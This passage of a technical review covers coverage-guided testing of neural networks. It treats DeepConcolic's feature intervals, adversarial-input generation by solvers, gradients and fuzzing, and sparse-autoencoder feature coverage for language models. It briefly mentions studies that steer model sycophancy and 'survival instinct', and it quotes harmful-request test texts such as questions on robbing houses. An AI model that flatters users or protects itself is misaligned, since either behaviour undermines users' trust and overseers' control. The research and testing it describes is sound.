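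*A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction* (Alshareef, 2023) gives some further support to the weights. Alshareef added a node that predicts the class label and found that the Bayesian network approximated the neural network's classifications decently. Disturbing different features changed the Bayesian network's accuracy by different amounts. This makes it more plausible that the features differ in importance, but she still disturbed them in the Bayesian network rather than in the neural network.

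#### Results with weighted coverage

Alshareef and colleagues tested both versions on two image classifiers, one for clothing and one for CIFAR-10. Without weights, 254 of 256 test-generation runs failed to reach full coverage within 100 iterations, and the median final coverage was around 0.87. Many runs started at exactly 0.33 and mostly stayed there. This is probably because some features had one ordinary interval and two outer ones. Tests that resemble the training data all fall into the ordinary interval, so they cover only one of the three.

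The paper reports higher coverage with weighting, especially on the combined score, but the comparison is weak because the weighted and unweighted scores are different measures. The unweighted combined score is always a product, while the paper gives two formulas for the weighted one, a product and an average, and doesn't make clear which the charts use. If feature coverage and dependence coverage are both 0.8, their product is 0.64 and their average is 0.8, so the choice of formula alone could produce a large improvement.

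In one pair of runs on the clothing classifier, the unweighted run generated 26 tests, covered two new intervals and raised its score from 0.810 to 0.841. The weighted run generated 30 tests, covered three new intervals and raised its score from 0.841 to 0.896. The paper describes all three as high-weight intervals, but two of them have a weight of 0.0159, the same amount that each interval adds to the unweighted score. Only the third, at 0.0237, counts for more than it would have without weighting. The weighted run found three adversarial examples and the unweighted run found one, but this difference is too small to draw conclusions from.

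### Monitoring a network in use

Berthier and colleagues also propose using the Bayesian network to monitor a neural network after deployment. For this, they fit the tables to the training data instead of a test suite. The monitor computes the probability of each new input's combination of intervals and flags the input as an outlier if the probability is zero.

Every input in the dataset used to fit the tables provably gets a probability above zero, so the monitor will never flag a training input. The proof doesn't cover new inputs. The monitor may flag a harmless one because its combination of intervals was absent from the training data, or miss a dangerous one because its features fall into familiar intervals. In the example with only daytime training images, dry roads had a feature value of −2.24, wet roads had 2.24, and a dry road at night had 1.34. With two equal-width intervals, the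 night image shares an interval with the wet roads, so the monitor accepts it. The density method would give the gap between the two groups its own interval, so the monitor would flag the night image.

Filling in unseen combinations with equal probabilities would also weaken the monitor, because an input that combined familiar values in a new way could still get a probability above zero.

The other kind of monitoring looks for gradual change. The operator collects inputs from real use, fits a copy of the Bayesian network to them, and compares its tables with the originals. If an interval held 5% of the training inputs but holds 30% of recent ones, the neural network is working under different conditions from those it was trained for. Berthier and colleagues' 2021 experiments covered only test generation and did not measure how often either monitor raises false alarms or misses outliers. Alshareef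 later found that the distance between the original and disturbed distributions could reveal a shift. She produced those shifts by moving feature values between intervals or using adversarial attacks, and a change in weather or lighting might be harder to detect.

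## Generating inputs that reach an unexercised feature value

An empty feature interval, such as "feature 2 above 123", is a target inside the network, but it doesn't specify which input would produce such a value. To fill the interval, a generator has to work backwards from the feature value to the pixels. DeepConcolic does this by solving equations. Other tools follow gradients, change inputs at random, or search through drawings and simulated roads.

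### Solving for an input

Concolic testing comes from software engineering. It alternates concrete runs of a program with symbolic analysis, in which a solver treats the inputs as unknowns and works out values that would exercise something new. Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the method to hidden features. DeepConcolic starts with a suite of correctly classified inputs and repeats these steps:

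1. Choose an interval that less than a share ε of the tests reach.
2. Choose as the seed the test whose feature value is closest to either end of the interval.
3. Write the network's layers, up to the one with the feature, as linear equations and inequalities. Add the interval as two more inequalities.
4. Solve for the input that satisfies all of these with the smallest possible change to any single pixel.
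5. Run the new input through the network. Reject it if a pixel has changed by more than a set limit or, as an option, if its feature value is no closer to the target than the seed's.
6. Compare the network's answers for the new input and the seed. If they differ, record an adversarial example and don't use it as a seed.
7. Update the probability tables and go back to the first step.

To raise feature-dependence coverage, the tool targets an entry in one of the tables. The solver then has to find an input whose feature values fall within one interval in a layer and a combination of intervals in the layer before. In the weighted version by Alshareef and colleagues, the tool first tries the interval whose feature has the largest weight.

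A case with two pixels is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the seed is (0.5, 0.5) and a layer computes two weighted sums, u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂. The feature is f = u + 2v. For the seed, u is 1, v is 0 and f is 1.0. If the empty interval begins at 1.6, the solver has to

minimise t, subject to

- |x₁ − 0.5| ≤ t and |x₂ − 0.5| ≤ t
- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- u + 2v ≥ 1.6

The interval's upper end adds another inequality, which doesn't matter here. In terms of the pixels, f = 3x₁ − x₂. Raising x₁ by t and lowering x₂ by t adds 4t to the feature, the most that any change of at most t per pixel can add. The feature has to rise by 0.6, so t = 0.15 and the new input is (0.65, 0.35). When the tool runs this input, u is still 1, v is 0.3 and f is 1.6.

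The answer depends on how the tool measures change. Changing only x₁ would require raising it by 0.2, which is a larger change to one pixel but leaves the other untouched. DeepConcolic's second search method, pixelwise optimisation, changes as few pixels as possible and would return (0.7, 0.5). A linear solver can't minimise the number of changed pixels because that number isn't a linear function of the pixel values.

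### Why solutions miss their targets

When Berthier and colleagues ran the solver's new inputs through the network, many feature values fell outside the target interval, and a new input could end up farther from the target than its seed. The researchers attribute this to the information lost when many neurons are reduced to a few features, and to layers that linear constraints can't describe exactly, such as max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest activation in each group.

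The first explanation is hard to accept. A PCA or ICA feature is exactly a weighted sum of the neurons' values plus a constant, and the solver constrains that same sum. If the solver had the right neuron values, the feature would fall in the interval, no matter how much other information was left out.

The ReLU constraints are a better explanation, although the paper doesn't mention them as a cause. For a neuron with weighted sum u and activation h, the printed constraints are h ≥ u and h ≥ 0. The true activation is the smallest number that satisfies both, but the solver can return any larger one.

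Suppose the next layer computes s = ReLU(u) + 2·ReLU(v), and the target is s ≥ 1.6. The seed gives s = 1. The solver can leave both pixels at 0.5 and set the second activation, ReLU(v), to 0.3, although the network would compute 0. This makes s equal 1.6 in the solver's equations, but it is still 1 in the network. The input (0.65, 0.35) would reach the target in the network, but nothing in the constraints leads the solver to it.

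For each attempt, DeepConcolic draws a random minimum change, by default between 0.004 and 0.104 on image data, and requires the solver to change at least one pixel by at least that much. The tutorial by Berthier and colleagues lists eight distances from runs with the linear solver, some of them for neuron criteria, and all eight are within this range. This would be expected if the random minimum often determined the size of the change and the target hardly constrained it, but eight values are weak evidence.

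A stricter encoding keeps each neuron on or off, as it was for the seed, which makes the network exactly linear. Sun and colleagues used this encoding to generate pairs for sign-sign coverage, but it prevents the solver from finding inputs that switch a neuron. If the second neuron has to stay off, the closest solution is (0.8, 0.8), which changes each pixel by 0.3. DeepConcolic would reject this solution because its default limit is 0.25.

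Berthier and colleagues treat max-pooling in this stricter way. The neuron that was largest in its group for the seed must remain the largest, so the solver may find no solution when another seed would have led to one. A failed attempt therefore doesn't prove that an interval is unreachable. If the solver used only the loose ReLU constraints and found no solution, then no suitable input would exist within the limits on pixel change, because those constraints allow everything the network can do.

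#### Holding the other features fixed

Berthier and colleagues tried to reduce the misses by requiring every other feature in the layer to keep the seed's value. In the two-pixel case, suppose the layer has a second feature, g = 2u − v, which equals x₁ + 3x₂. It is 2.0 for the seed and 1.7 for (0.65, 0.35). Keeping g at 2.0 changes the solution to (0.68, 0.44) and raises the largest pixel change from 0.15 to 0.18. The added requirement gives the solver less freedom to satisfy the equations with neuron values that the network wouldn't produce.

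They compared 40 runs with this rule and 40 without it. With the rule, the generated inputs were closer to their targets overall. But each new input improved on its seed by about the same amount with or without the rule. In a network with a max-pooling layer, the rule hardly helped.

The tool also keeps many inputs that miss the target interval. When it rejected all of them, it soon ran out of seeds. An input that has moved part of the way toward the interval can seed another attempt, so the tool may reach the interval in several steps.

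### The 2021 experiments

Berthier and colleagues tested the generator on small MNIST classifiers. The main one was about 98% accurate and had a single convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, followed by fully connected layers of 42 and 10 neurons. They measured coverage in the two fully connected layers and ran the generator 360 times for each criterion, varying the number of features, the extraction method and the intervals. Each run started with 10, 100 or 1,000 correctly classified images and lasted up to 100 iterations.

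With feature coverage as the goal, between 10% and 60% of the iterations produced a new test. Coverage rose in sudden steps and often stayed level for long stretches even as new tests were added, because an input that gets closer to an interval without entering it adds nothing to the score. The minimum share makes these plateaus longer, because a large suite needs several new tests before an empty interval counts as covered. The large starting suites still did better within 100 iterations, probably because they offered more seeds close to each target.

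The tool found most of its adversarial examples in the first 30 to 40 iterations. Most came from runs that included the two outer intervals. Berthier and colleagues conclude that aiming outside the training range is a good way to find corner cases.

When the goal was feature-dependence coverage, many runs stopped early. In some, the tool had already tried every available pair of target and seed. In others, dependence coverage had reached 100% while some feature intervals were still empty. This would make sense if the tool counts a combination as covered even when no test has produced it, as the tutorial's figures in the previous section suggest.

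The experiments don't establish that aiming at features finds more faults than aiming at neurons. To compare the two, Berthier and colleagues show a few of their own adversarial examples next to a single image from earlier work by Sun and colleagues, in which DeepConcolic aimed at neurons. The changes in the older image are scattered over small groups of pixels, while those in the new ones seem to fall on the parts of the digit that affect the feature. A real test would count the faults each method finds in the same network with the same computing time.

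#### What an attempt costs

The tutorial uses a somewhat larger clothing classifier. With 100 starting tests and feature coverage as the goal, ten iterations of linear programming take up to ten minutes. In the printed run, the tool kept five new tests, none of them adversarial, and coverage stayed at 86.7%. Ten iterations of pixelwise optimisation produced four tests, one of them adversarial, and raised coverage to 95.6%. These are single short runs, but they suggest that the linear encoding is the weak point, since pixelwise optimisation doesn't use it.

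The number of variables and constraints grows with the depth of the layer. For dependence coverage, ten iterations can take up to an hour even with a fast commercial solver. Pixelwise optimisation is much faster, at least for neuron coverage, where 100 iterations took less than a minute.

The solver sometimes fails to produce any tests, as it did on the network that recognises activities from smartphone sensors. Starting from one input that left three neurons uncovered, it used all 100 iterations without success. A pixelwise run that started from a different random input also had three neurons left to cover, and it covered them in three iterations. The two runs can't be compared directly because their seeds and uncovered neurons differed, but they illustrate the risk of relying on a single seed.

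### Following the gradient of a feature

Gradient methods work directly on the network, so they don't need the linear encoding. DeepXplore changes the input in small steps along the gradient of a neuron's activation. The same calculation works for a feature because a feature is a weighted sum of neuron activations.

In the two-pixel case, the gradient of f is (3, −1). Moving along it until f reaches 1.6 gives (0.68, 0.44), the closest such input to the seed in straight-line distance. If the tool uses only the signs of the gradient and changes both pixels by the same amount, it reaches (0.65, 0.35), which is also the linear solver's answer.

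With s as the target, the seed is exactly where the second neuron switches on. Most software sets ReLU's slope at that point to zero, so the gradient of s is (1, 1) and the search moves toward (0.8, 0.8). That input reaches the target in the real network, but it changes the pixels twice as much as necessary. If all the relevant neurons are off, the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction.

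Each gradient step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so the method can handle networks too large for a linear solver. DeepConcolic includes a gradient engine, but the tutorial uses it for sign-sign coverage, not hidden features. It generated seven tests in ten iterations, compared with three for linear programming. None of the seven was adversarial, although the tutorial describes gradient engines as more likely to find adversarial examples. The gradient run used a looser version of the criterion, so the coverage scores aren't comparable.

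### Random changes with coverage feedback

A fuzzer changes the input at random instead. If it changes both pixels in the small example by random amounts of up to 0.2, the feature reaches 1.6 in about one of 24 attempts. Each attempt takes only one run of the network.

Random changes are much less likely to reach a new feature value when an image has more pixels, because their effects mostly cancel out. Suppose a feature weights 784 pixels equally, some positively and others negatively. If every pixel changes by a random amount within some limit, the feature typically moves about 2% as far as it would if every pixel changed by the full limit in the right direction. Image fuzzers therefore rely largely on changes to the whole picture, such as brightness or rotation, which change many pixels together.

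*DeepHunter* uses eight such changes. Four alter pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) and four move the image (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating it). It applies at most one change of the second kind to any image, because several in a row are more likely to make it meaningless. It can apply the others repeatedly as long as the result satisfies one of two conditions:

- fewer than a share α of the pixels have changed, by any amount
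- no pixel has changed by more than a share β of the full brightness range

The tool takes inputs in batches so the network can process many at once, and it keeps any batch that increases coverage. It favors batches it has seldom used and makes more attempts on images that still have room to change.

The 2018 experiments ran on seven networks, from a digit classifier with 52 neurons to ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 94,000. Each run lasted 24 hours and followed one of six neuron criteria. Average coverage rose under all six. The average k-multisection score rose from 28.8% to 75.8%, but the average boundary score rose only from 0.4% to 10.8%.

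A fault here is an altered image that the network classifies differently from the original. *DeepHunter* found about 19,500 faults across the seven networks when guided by neuron coverage, 34,600 with k-multisection coverage, and 54,200 with bottom-k coverage. Bottom-k coverage counts the neurons that are among the k least active in their layer on at least one test. It rose by only four percentage points on average, so the size of a coverage increase is a poor predictor of how many faults a fuzzer will find.

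The fuzzer found no faults on ResNet-20 when neuron coverage guided it. After 24 batches, no new input increased the coverage score, so the fuzzer discarded everything it made and kept returning to the same batches. A single mild change was rarely enough to cause an error. Coverage feedback helps partly by letting changes build up, but they stop building up once the score stops rising. A fuzzer that counted feature intervals could stall in the same way, especially with only a few wide intervals.

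The generated tests were also useful for comparing versions of a network. Two earlier versions of LeNet-5, saved at different stages of training, had accuracies of 98.3% and 98.9% on the ordinary test set. On tests generated for the final version under boundary coverage, they scored 88.4% and 96.9%, a much wider gap. These tests included only images that the final version classified correctly, so they can't be used to find its weaknesses.

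*DeepHunter* guides its search with neurons, so a tester can't easily tell what a new test has exercised. *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*, by Huang, Sun and colleagues, presents NSGen, a tool meant to solve this. NSGen identifies the neurons critical to a decision, describes in words what each responds to, and joins the descriptions into a readable decision path. The fuzzer then uses the similarity between the original and altered inputs to choose which changes to pursue.

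Huang and colleagues tested NSGen on three image classifiers and four data sets, including ImageNet, and compared it with 12 coverage criteria. It triggered 21.4% to 61.2% more faults than the best existing criterion, which suggests that meaning can help guide a search. But NSGen assigns words to neurons, and a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is hard to describe with one phrase. DeepConcolic instead extracts features from combinations of neurons.

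### Searching a map of features

In *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021) start from features that people can name. Their tool, DeepHyperion-CS, arranges tests on a grid with these features as its axes. For handwritten digits, the axes might be how bold the stroke is and how broken up the digit is.

To choose the axes, people first described how sample inputs differed. Three assessors used 30 digits to agree on what each feature meant, then rated 600 more. Zohdinasab and colleagues kept a feature only if they could compute it in a way that matched these ratings. The number of light pixels had a correlation of 0.67 with perceived boldness. Their formula for smoothness had a correlation of only 0.05 with the ratings, so they dropped that feature.

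The search fills the grid as follows:

1. Place a varied set of starting inputs in the cells that match their feature values.
2. Pick an input from the grid and alter it slightly.
3. Run the system and measure how close it came to failing. For digits, this is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative number means an error.
4. Put the new input in its cell if the cell is empty or if the new input came closer to failure than the one already there.

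DeepHyperion-CS adds a rule for the second step that favours inputs whose altered versions have often been placed on the grid. It scores each input by dividing the number of successful placements by the number of times it has picked that input. An input that has produced one successful version in four attempts scores 0.25. Untried inputs score 1, so they tend to be picked early.

The tool changes a digit by converting it into curves, moving one of the points that define them, and drawing the digit again. For a lane-keeping system, it moves points along the centre line of a road and tests the car in a simulator. The results still look like pen strokes and roads, unlike most images with random pixel changes.

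DeepHyperion-CS found significantly more failures than the original DeepHyperion on five of six combinations of features, and was up to 65% more efficient. It also filled up to 200% more cells than the systems' training data. Developers can use the finished grid to see where a system fails. In one example, the digit classifier failed on thin strokes throughout the bottom row of the grid.

These axes describe the input rather than what the network has learned, so they have the same limitation as latent variables. If the network depends on a property that nobody thought to include, the grid won't reveal the gap. But the search only needs a number for each input. A tester could use PCA or ICA features as the axes, run every redrawn digit through the network, and place it on the grid by its hidden feature values. The grid would be harder to read, but it could show gaps that the assessors hadn't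 noticed.

A generative model can replace the curves when nobody has a good way to describe the inputs, as with ordinary photographs. The tool changes the latent variables, decodes them into an image and measures the feature value. Zohdinasab and colleagues point out that this depends on a representative training set and a well-trained generator, which may be difficult to get for complex problems. If the training set contained no flooded roads, the generator probably won't help fill an interval that only flooded roads can reach.

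### Cost and reach

| Route | Cost of an attempt | Reach | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | About a minute on a small network, more for deeper layers | Aims at a particular interval but often misses | Largest change to any pixel |
| Gradient steps | One pass forwards and one back per step | Suits large networks but can stall where neurons are off | Set by the tester |
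| Fuzzing | One run of the network | Suits large networks but can't aim | Only certain transformations, within set limits |
| Feature map | One run per digit, or one simulation per road | Spreads tests over chosen features | Changes the drawing or the road, not the pixels |

Linear programming makes the most sense when a tester wants to reach one particular interval in a small network. Faster methods can make thousands of attempts in the same time, and DeepConcolic still has to run the network to check whether a solution worked. For larger networks, it looks more promising to combine methods, using gradients to aim at an interval and redrawn or decoded inputs to keep the result believable. This combination should be tested against plain fuzzing with the same amount of computation.

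### Realistic inputs and correct labels

A generated input can have an obvious label even if it looks unrealistic, like a clear digit with a few bright specks. A search can also produce a realistic input that no longer matches its original label. For example, closing the top of a 4 may produce an ordinary 9. If the tool still uses "4" as the correct label, it will report a fault when the network correctly answers "9".

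Even a small change might alter an image's meaning, though *DeepHunter* assumes it doesn't. If the tool's α were 0.02, for example, it could turn 15 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image from black to white, which might be enough to close a gap in a thin stroke.

Changes can also accumulate in DeepConcolic, because it compares each new image with its seed, which may itself be a generated image. With the default limit of 0.25, a pixel could go from black to white in four steps without any step breaking the limit. *DeepHunter* instead compares each new image with the original, or with the version just after the image was moved or rotated.

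The tutorial's two runs for feature coverage produced only one adversarial example, which differs from its seed by five pixels. But the tool had generated that seed, apparently by changing 14 pixels in one of the original tests. The adversarial example may therefore differ by up to 19 pixels from that original test, the last image whose label somebody had checked.

The outer intervals make the problem worse, because the inputs that reach them are more likely to be unrealistic. Most of the adversarial examples in the 2021 experiments came from runs with outer intervals, so it would be particularly useful to know how many of those examples a person would accept as realistic.

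Sensor data are harder to check by eye. The smartphone network takes 561 values calculated from movement recordings, and many of them depend on the same signals. If a tool changes one value but not the related ones, the result may be an input that no recording could produce. DeepConcolic has an optional filter for such cases. It compares the density of training inputs around a new input with the density around its neighbours, and rejects the new input if it is too isolated.

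By default, the filter measures cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of values and ignores their overall size, so doubling all 561 values leaves the distance at zero. On the same network, the tutorial plots 1,714 generated inputs that were correctly classified and 54 that were adversarial against the training data. Berthier and colleagues suggest that experts in the kind of data being tested could devise better checks.

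The most reliable check is to show people a random sample of the generated inputs without the original labels, and ask what each one is and whether it could occur in practice. Suppose one tool reports 1,000 faults and people confirm the expected label for 60% of a sample, while another reports 700 and people confirm 95%. By this estimate, the second tool found more real faults (665) than the first (600).

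## Feature coverage in language models

Much of the method used for images can't be applied to language models, because they work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A generator can brighten a pixel by 1%, but words don't allow such small changes, so a solver or a gradient step doesn't lead directly to a new sentence. The model also produces new activations at every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each layer outputs 4,096 numbers per token, or about 205,000 for a 50-token question. The answers are open-ended, so there is often no single label to check them against.

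The probability tables don't help either, because they already become unmanageable with ten features per layer. Using only a few features would keep the tables small, but those features could hardly summarise a layer that handles every topic people write about. Some researchers have returned to neuron criteria, as in *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Transformer-based Language Models* (2026). Others have dropped the tables and use sparse autoencoders, which extract tens of thousands of features from a layer.

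### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder turns the activations at one token into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. In a common version, the two steps are

z = ReLU(xW) and x̂ = zWᵀ

where x is the list of d activations, z the list of k feature values and x̂ the reconstruction. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and k is much larger than d. Training adjusts W to minimise

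‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets how strongly. Another way to limit the number of features used is to keep the K largest values at each token and set the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (2, 0.1) give feature values of 2, 0.1 and 1.28. Keeping only the largest value reconstructs the activations as (2, 0), with a squared error of 0.01. Keeping all three gives (2.77, 1.12), which is much worse because the directions overlap and their sum includes the same activation twice. The activations (1.2, 1.6) give feature values of 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the third feature alone reconstructs them exactly. The autoencoder can therefore have more features than neurons, as superposition requires, as long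 as few are active at once.

### Coverage over a dictionary of features

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, define coverage over such a dictionary. A text produces a value for each feature at every token, and they keep the highest:

gᵢ(x) = max zᵢ(x, t) over all tokens t

Feature i is active in text x if gᵢ(x) exceeds a threshold δ. Coverage is the share of task-relevant features active somewhere in a reference set that are also active in at least one text of the set being scored. (The printed formula also counts relevant features that are active only in the scored set, which could push the result above 100%.)

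For example, testers might want to know how a chatbot handles harmful requests. Suppose the reference set activates five relevant features, and the test suite has three texts:

| Text | Theft | Drugs | Exam cheating | Threats | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which houses are easiest to rob? | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How do I cheat in tomorrow's test? | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Is it safe to mix these pills? | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

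The suite covers four of the five features (80%) with δ = 0 and two (40%) with δ = 1. In both cases, "threats" is an obvious target for the next test.

This score meets the three requirements that Kim and colleagues set for coverage, as long as the reference set and the relevant features stay fixed. But it treats each feature separately and only as on or off, so it misses combinations, as neuron coverage does. A suite with one threat and one joke covers both features without testing a threat phrased as a joke. Counting pairs is possible in principle, but a dictionary of 65,536 features has about 8.6 billion on/off combinations across all pairs.

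### Writing texts for missing features

Li and colleagues developed the measure to improve training data. Their method works as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using about 711,000 queries. It has 65,536 features, of which at most 20 are active at each token.
2. For each feature, collect the ten passages with the highest values. Ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to summarise what they share and rate how relevant it is to the task. Drop features rated below "maybe".
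3. List the relevant features that are active in the reference set but not in the existing data.
4. For each missing feature, have a language model write texts that fit the summary. Run them through the autoencoder and pick one with a high value and one with a low value.
5. Show the model both as examples and ask for more texts. Keep the ones with the highest values for the missing feature.

In one case, the top passages contained questions about which banks or houses to rob, and the model wrote a question about what to steal from a rich neighbour.

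For the task of detecting toxic requests, the contrasting examples raised coverage from 69.6% to 81.8% at a threshold of zero. At a threshold of 1, the full method reached only 45.8%, so many of the new texts activated their features weakly. The 81.8% is 175 of the 214 features that were missing at the start, not a share of all relevant features. In one of the smaller tasks, 80% coverage means four features out of five.

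Li and colleagues trained models on the new texts and compared the results with those from seven other ways of generating data, using the same number of generated texts for each. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Task | Baseline | Best other method | Missing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic requests | 39.0 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Predicting which answer people prefer | 62.9 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
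| Steering sycophancy | 16.7 | 21.3 | 40.7 |
| Steering survival instinct | −2.0 | 23.3 | 40.0 |
| Following instructions | 1.8 | 11.1 | 21.3 |

The toxicity score measures how well the classifier ranks toxic requests above harmless ones. The steering scores measure how much changing the model's activations can raise or lower its tendency to flatter users or protect itself. The last row is the share of answers that a judge model preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's.

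The 23.6-point gain on toxicity looks too large, and part of it probably comes from training more of the network. A second experiment with the same baseline trained only the final classification layer, and the method reached 49.1. The method's lead over the best other method, just under four points in both experiments, is more trustworthy.

Targeting missing, relevant features worked much better than two alternatives. Texts written for randomly chosen features raised the toxicity score to 50.6, and texts written for clusters of raw activations raised it to 45.6. It's unclear how much of the advantage is due to the features being missing, because many random features are irrelevant (one responds to the word "According"). A fairer control would be to write more texts for relevant features that the data already covered.

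Li and colleagues also varied how many of the missing features they covered. Raising coverage from 30% to 100% increased the toxicity score from 45.6 to 49.1 when they trained only the final layer. The score also rose with coverage when they fixed the number of texts at 200, so the improvement wasn't just due to more data. On mathematics and programming problems, the method raised scores by at most about 1.5 points across three models. They suggest that reasoning may depend on several layers, while their features come from one.

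The features were also useful for other models. Qwen2-7B-Instruct improved 1.6 to 5.1 points more with missing features taken from Llama than with its own. This helps with training, but testing Qwen with Llama's features would measure how varied the texts are in the Llama features they activate, not which features they activate in Qwen.

#### Using the method for testing

Much of the procedure also applies to testing. A tester could compare a test suite with a sample of real user requests, list the features missing from the suite, and generate a text for each. The tester would then use the autoencoder to confirm that each text activates its feature, which avoids the missed targets that DeepConcolic had with its linear solver.

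Li and colleagues measured how much a model improved after training on these texts, not how often it answered them badly, so their results don't show that the texts would find faults. A tester would also need an oracle to judge every answer. The last step keeps the texts with the highest feature values, which are likely to be the clearest examples of a topic. Clear examples may be good for teaching a classifier, but a model that refuses a blunt question about burglary may fail on a vague one. A test generator should probably also keep some texts just above the threshold.

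### Finding what benchmarks leave out

In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) use autoencoder features to examine existing tests. They average each feature's value over the tokens of a question, then add up these averages across the whole benchmark. A feature's coverage score is its total divided by the mean total across all features, so a score of 1 means the feature is as active as the average one.

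They applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ten benchmarks for facts, mathematics, reasoning and bias. Coverage was very uneven across features. One of the ten most covered features was about English football, while one of the ten least covered was about keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for roleplay. They classed 314 features (about 1%), including several legal concepts, as missing from all ten benchmarks.

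This score is useful for ranking gaps but doesn't meet Kim and colleagues' requirements. Adding football questions raises the mean, which lowers the score of every unrelated feature even though no questions were removed. A low score also isn't necessarily a defect, since a mathematics benchmark has no reason to test roleplay. A language model judged between 4.9% and 34.5% of the Llama features relevant, depending on the benchmark.

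Bohacek and colleagues also score the model on each feature by weighting its mark on every question by the feature's average value in that question. If a feature has an average value of 0.8 in a question the model gets wrong and 0.2 in one it gets right, the score is 0.2. This brings the method closer to finding faults than coverage alone does, and it identified a known weakness, sycophancy. However, a low score may only mean that the feature tends to appear in hard questions.

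The same kind of features can describe a model's answers. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared responses from ten leading models and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous requests more often than the other nine. Testers could use such comparisons to notice behaviour they hadn't planned to test. To check a feature's description, *SAEExplainer* (2026) includes a prompt for generating varied sentences that should strongly activate the feature. These sentences could also serve as candidate tests.

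### Features that respond to wording

All of this depends on whether the features match their labels. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this for features that seem to detect reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated worked-out reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into the web text.

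In each combination, between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the inserted words, including those with small effects. In the 14 combinations for the three main models, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect. Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest response, which makes it easier to find an effect. Even so, many of these "reasoning" features evidently respond to particular words.

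Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each of 248 features that had not responded detected, and wrote counterexamples. For every feature, these included both texts that activated it without containing any reasoning and paraphrases of reasoning that no longer activated it. Many of the features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

The penalty on using many features may explain this. Suppose λ = 1 and all feature directions are at right angles. Minimising the training formula then shrinks every value by 0.5 and sets any value below 0.5 to zero. A recurring word that adds a vector of length 2 along one direction keeps a value of 1.5. If the reasoning also adds a vector of length 2, but spread evenly over 100 directions, its value in each direction is 0.2, so all 100 values become zero. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified model.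 Their proof shows how an autoencoder could capture wording but miss reasoning, but it doesn't establish that this happened in the features they tested.

A coverage measure could therefore count "Wait, the bus leaves at nine" as a test of reasoning. The problem is probably less serious for topics such as burglary, where the words and the topic usually occur together. Even then, a question about the history of bank robbery may activate the same feature as a request for help robbing a bank.

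Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of comparison. A model may represent reasoning across many features, and a feature that responds to wording may also carry some information about reasoning. In a small experiment, the researchers strongly amplified three features. Amplifying one of them reduced accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, so that feature can affect the answers. However, they compared this result only with no amplification, not with an equally large change in a random direction.

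### What the dictionary leaves out

Coverage misses anything that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In the two-neuron example, the activations (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1) give the same feature values when K is 1, so coverage can't distinguish them. Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error only slightly. Li and colleagues found a loss of 0.169 with 16,384 features and 0.155 with 131,072. Doubling K from 20 to 40 helped more, reducing the loss from 0.159 to 0.138. Testers could report the error on each test, since a text with an unusually large error may contain something that the dictionary can't represent.

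A bigger dictionary also changes what counts as a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that larger autoencoders may learn narrower or composite concepts, not just concepts that smaller ones missed. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for theft, and a larger one has separate features for bank robbery, burglary, shoplifting and pickpocketing. A suite with one question about robbing a bank covers 100% of the theft features in the first dictionary and 25% in the second. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the toxicity score hardly changed between 65,536 and 131,072 features, which is reassuring for training data but doesn't make coverage percentages from different dictionaries comparable.

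Some features may never activate on any text. If they stay in the denominator, full coverage is impossible. With two such features among ten, for example, the maximum is 80%. Li and colleagues avoid this by counting only features that are active in the reference set, but their rule also removes working features that happen to be absent from the reference texts. If neither the reference set nor the test suite contains a threat, for instance, that gap won't lower the score. Running a large and varied collection of texts through the autoencoder first would help to separate unused features from rare ones, though no finite collection can prove that a feature never activates.

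### Checking features before counting them

People mostly agree with the labels, but that doesn't settle these objections. In Li and colleagues' audit, two annotators confirmed that 84% to 86% of the sampled features were relevant to their tasks. But the sample included only features that GPT-4o mini had already accepted, so the audit can't show how many relevant features the model had wrongly dropped. The annotators were also shown the same ten top passages as the model, so they would have no way to notice if a feature was responding to a word that happened to occur in all of them. Measures of reconstruction and sparsity can't settle the matter either, as *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out, because they don't test whether features match meaningful concepts.

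Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used only the weights to identify which words each feature makes the model more likely to produce. In two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of the features favoured a coherent group of words, such as "cold", "frozen" and "ice". The exact share depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose.

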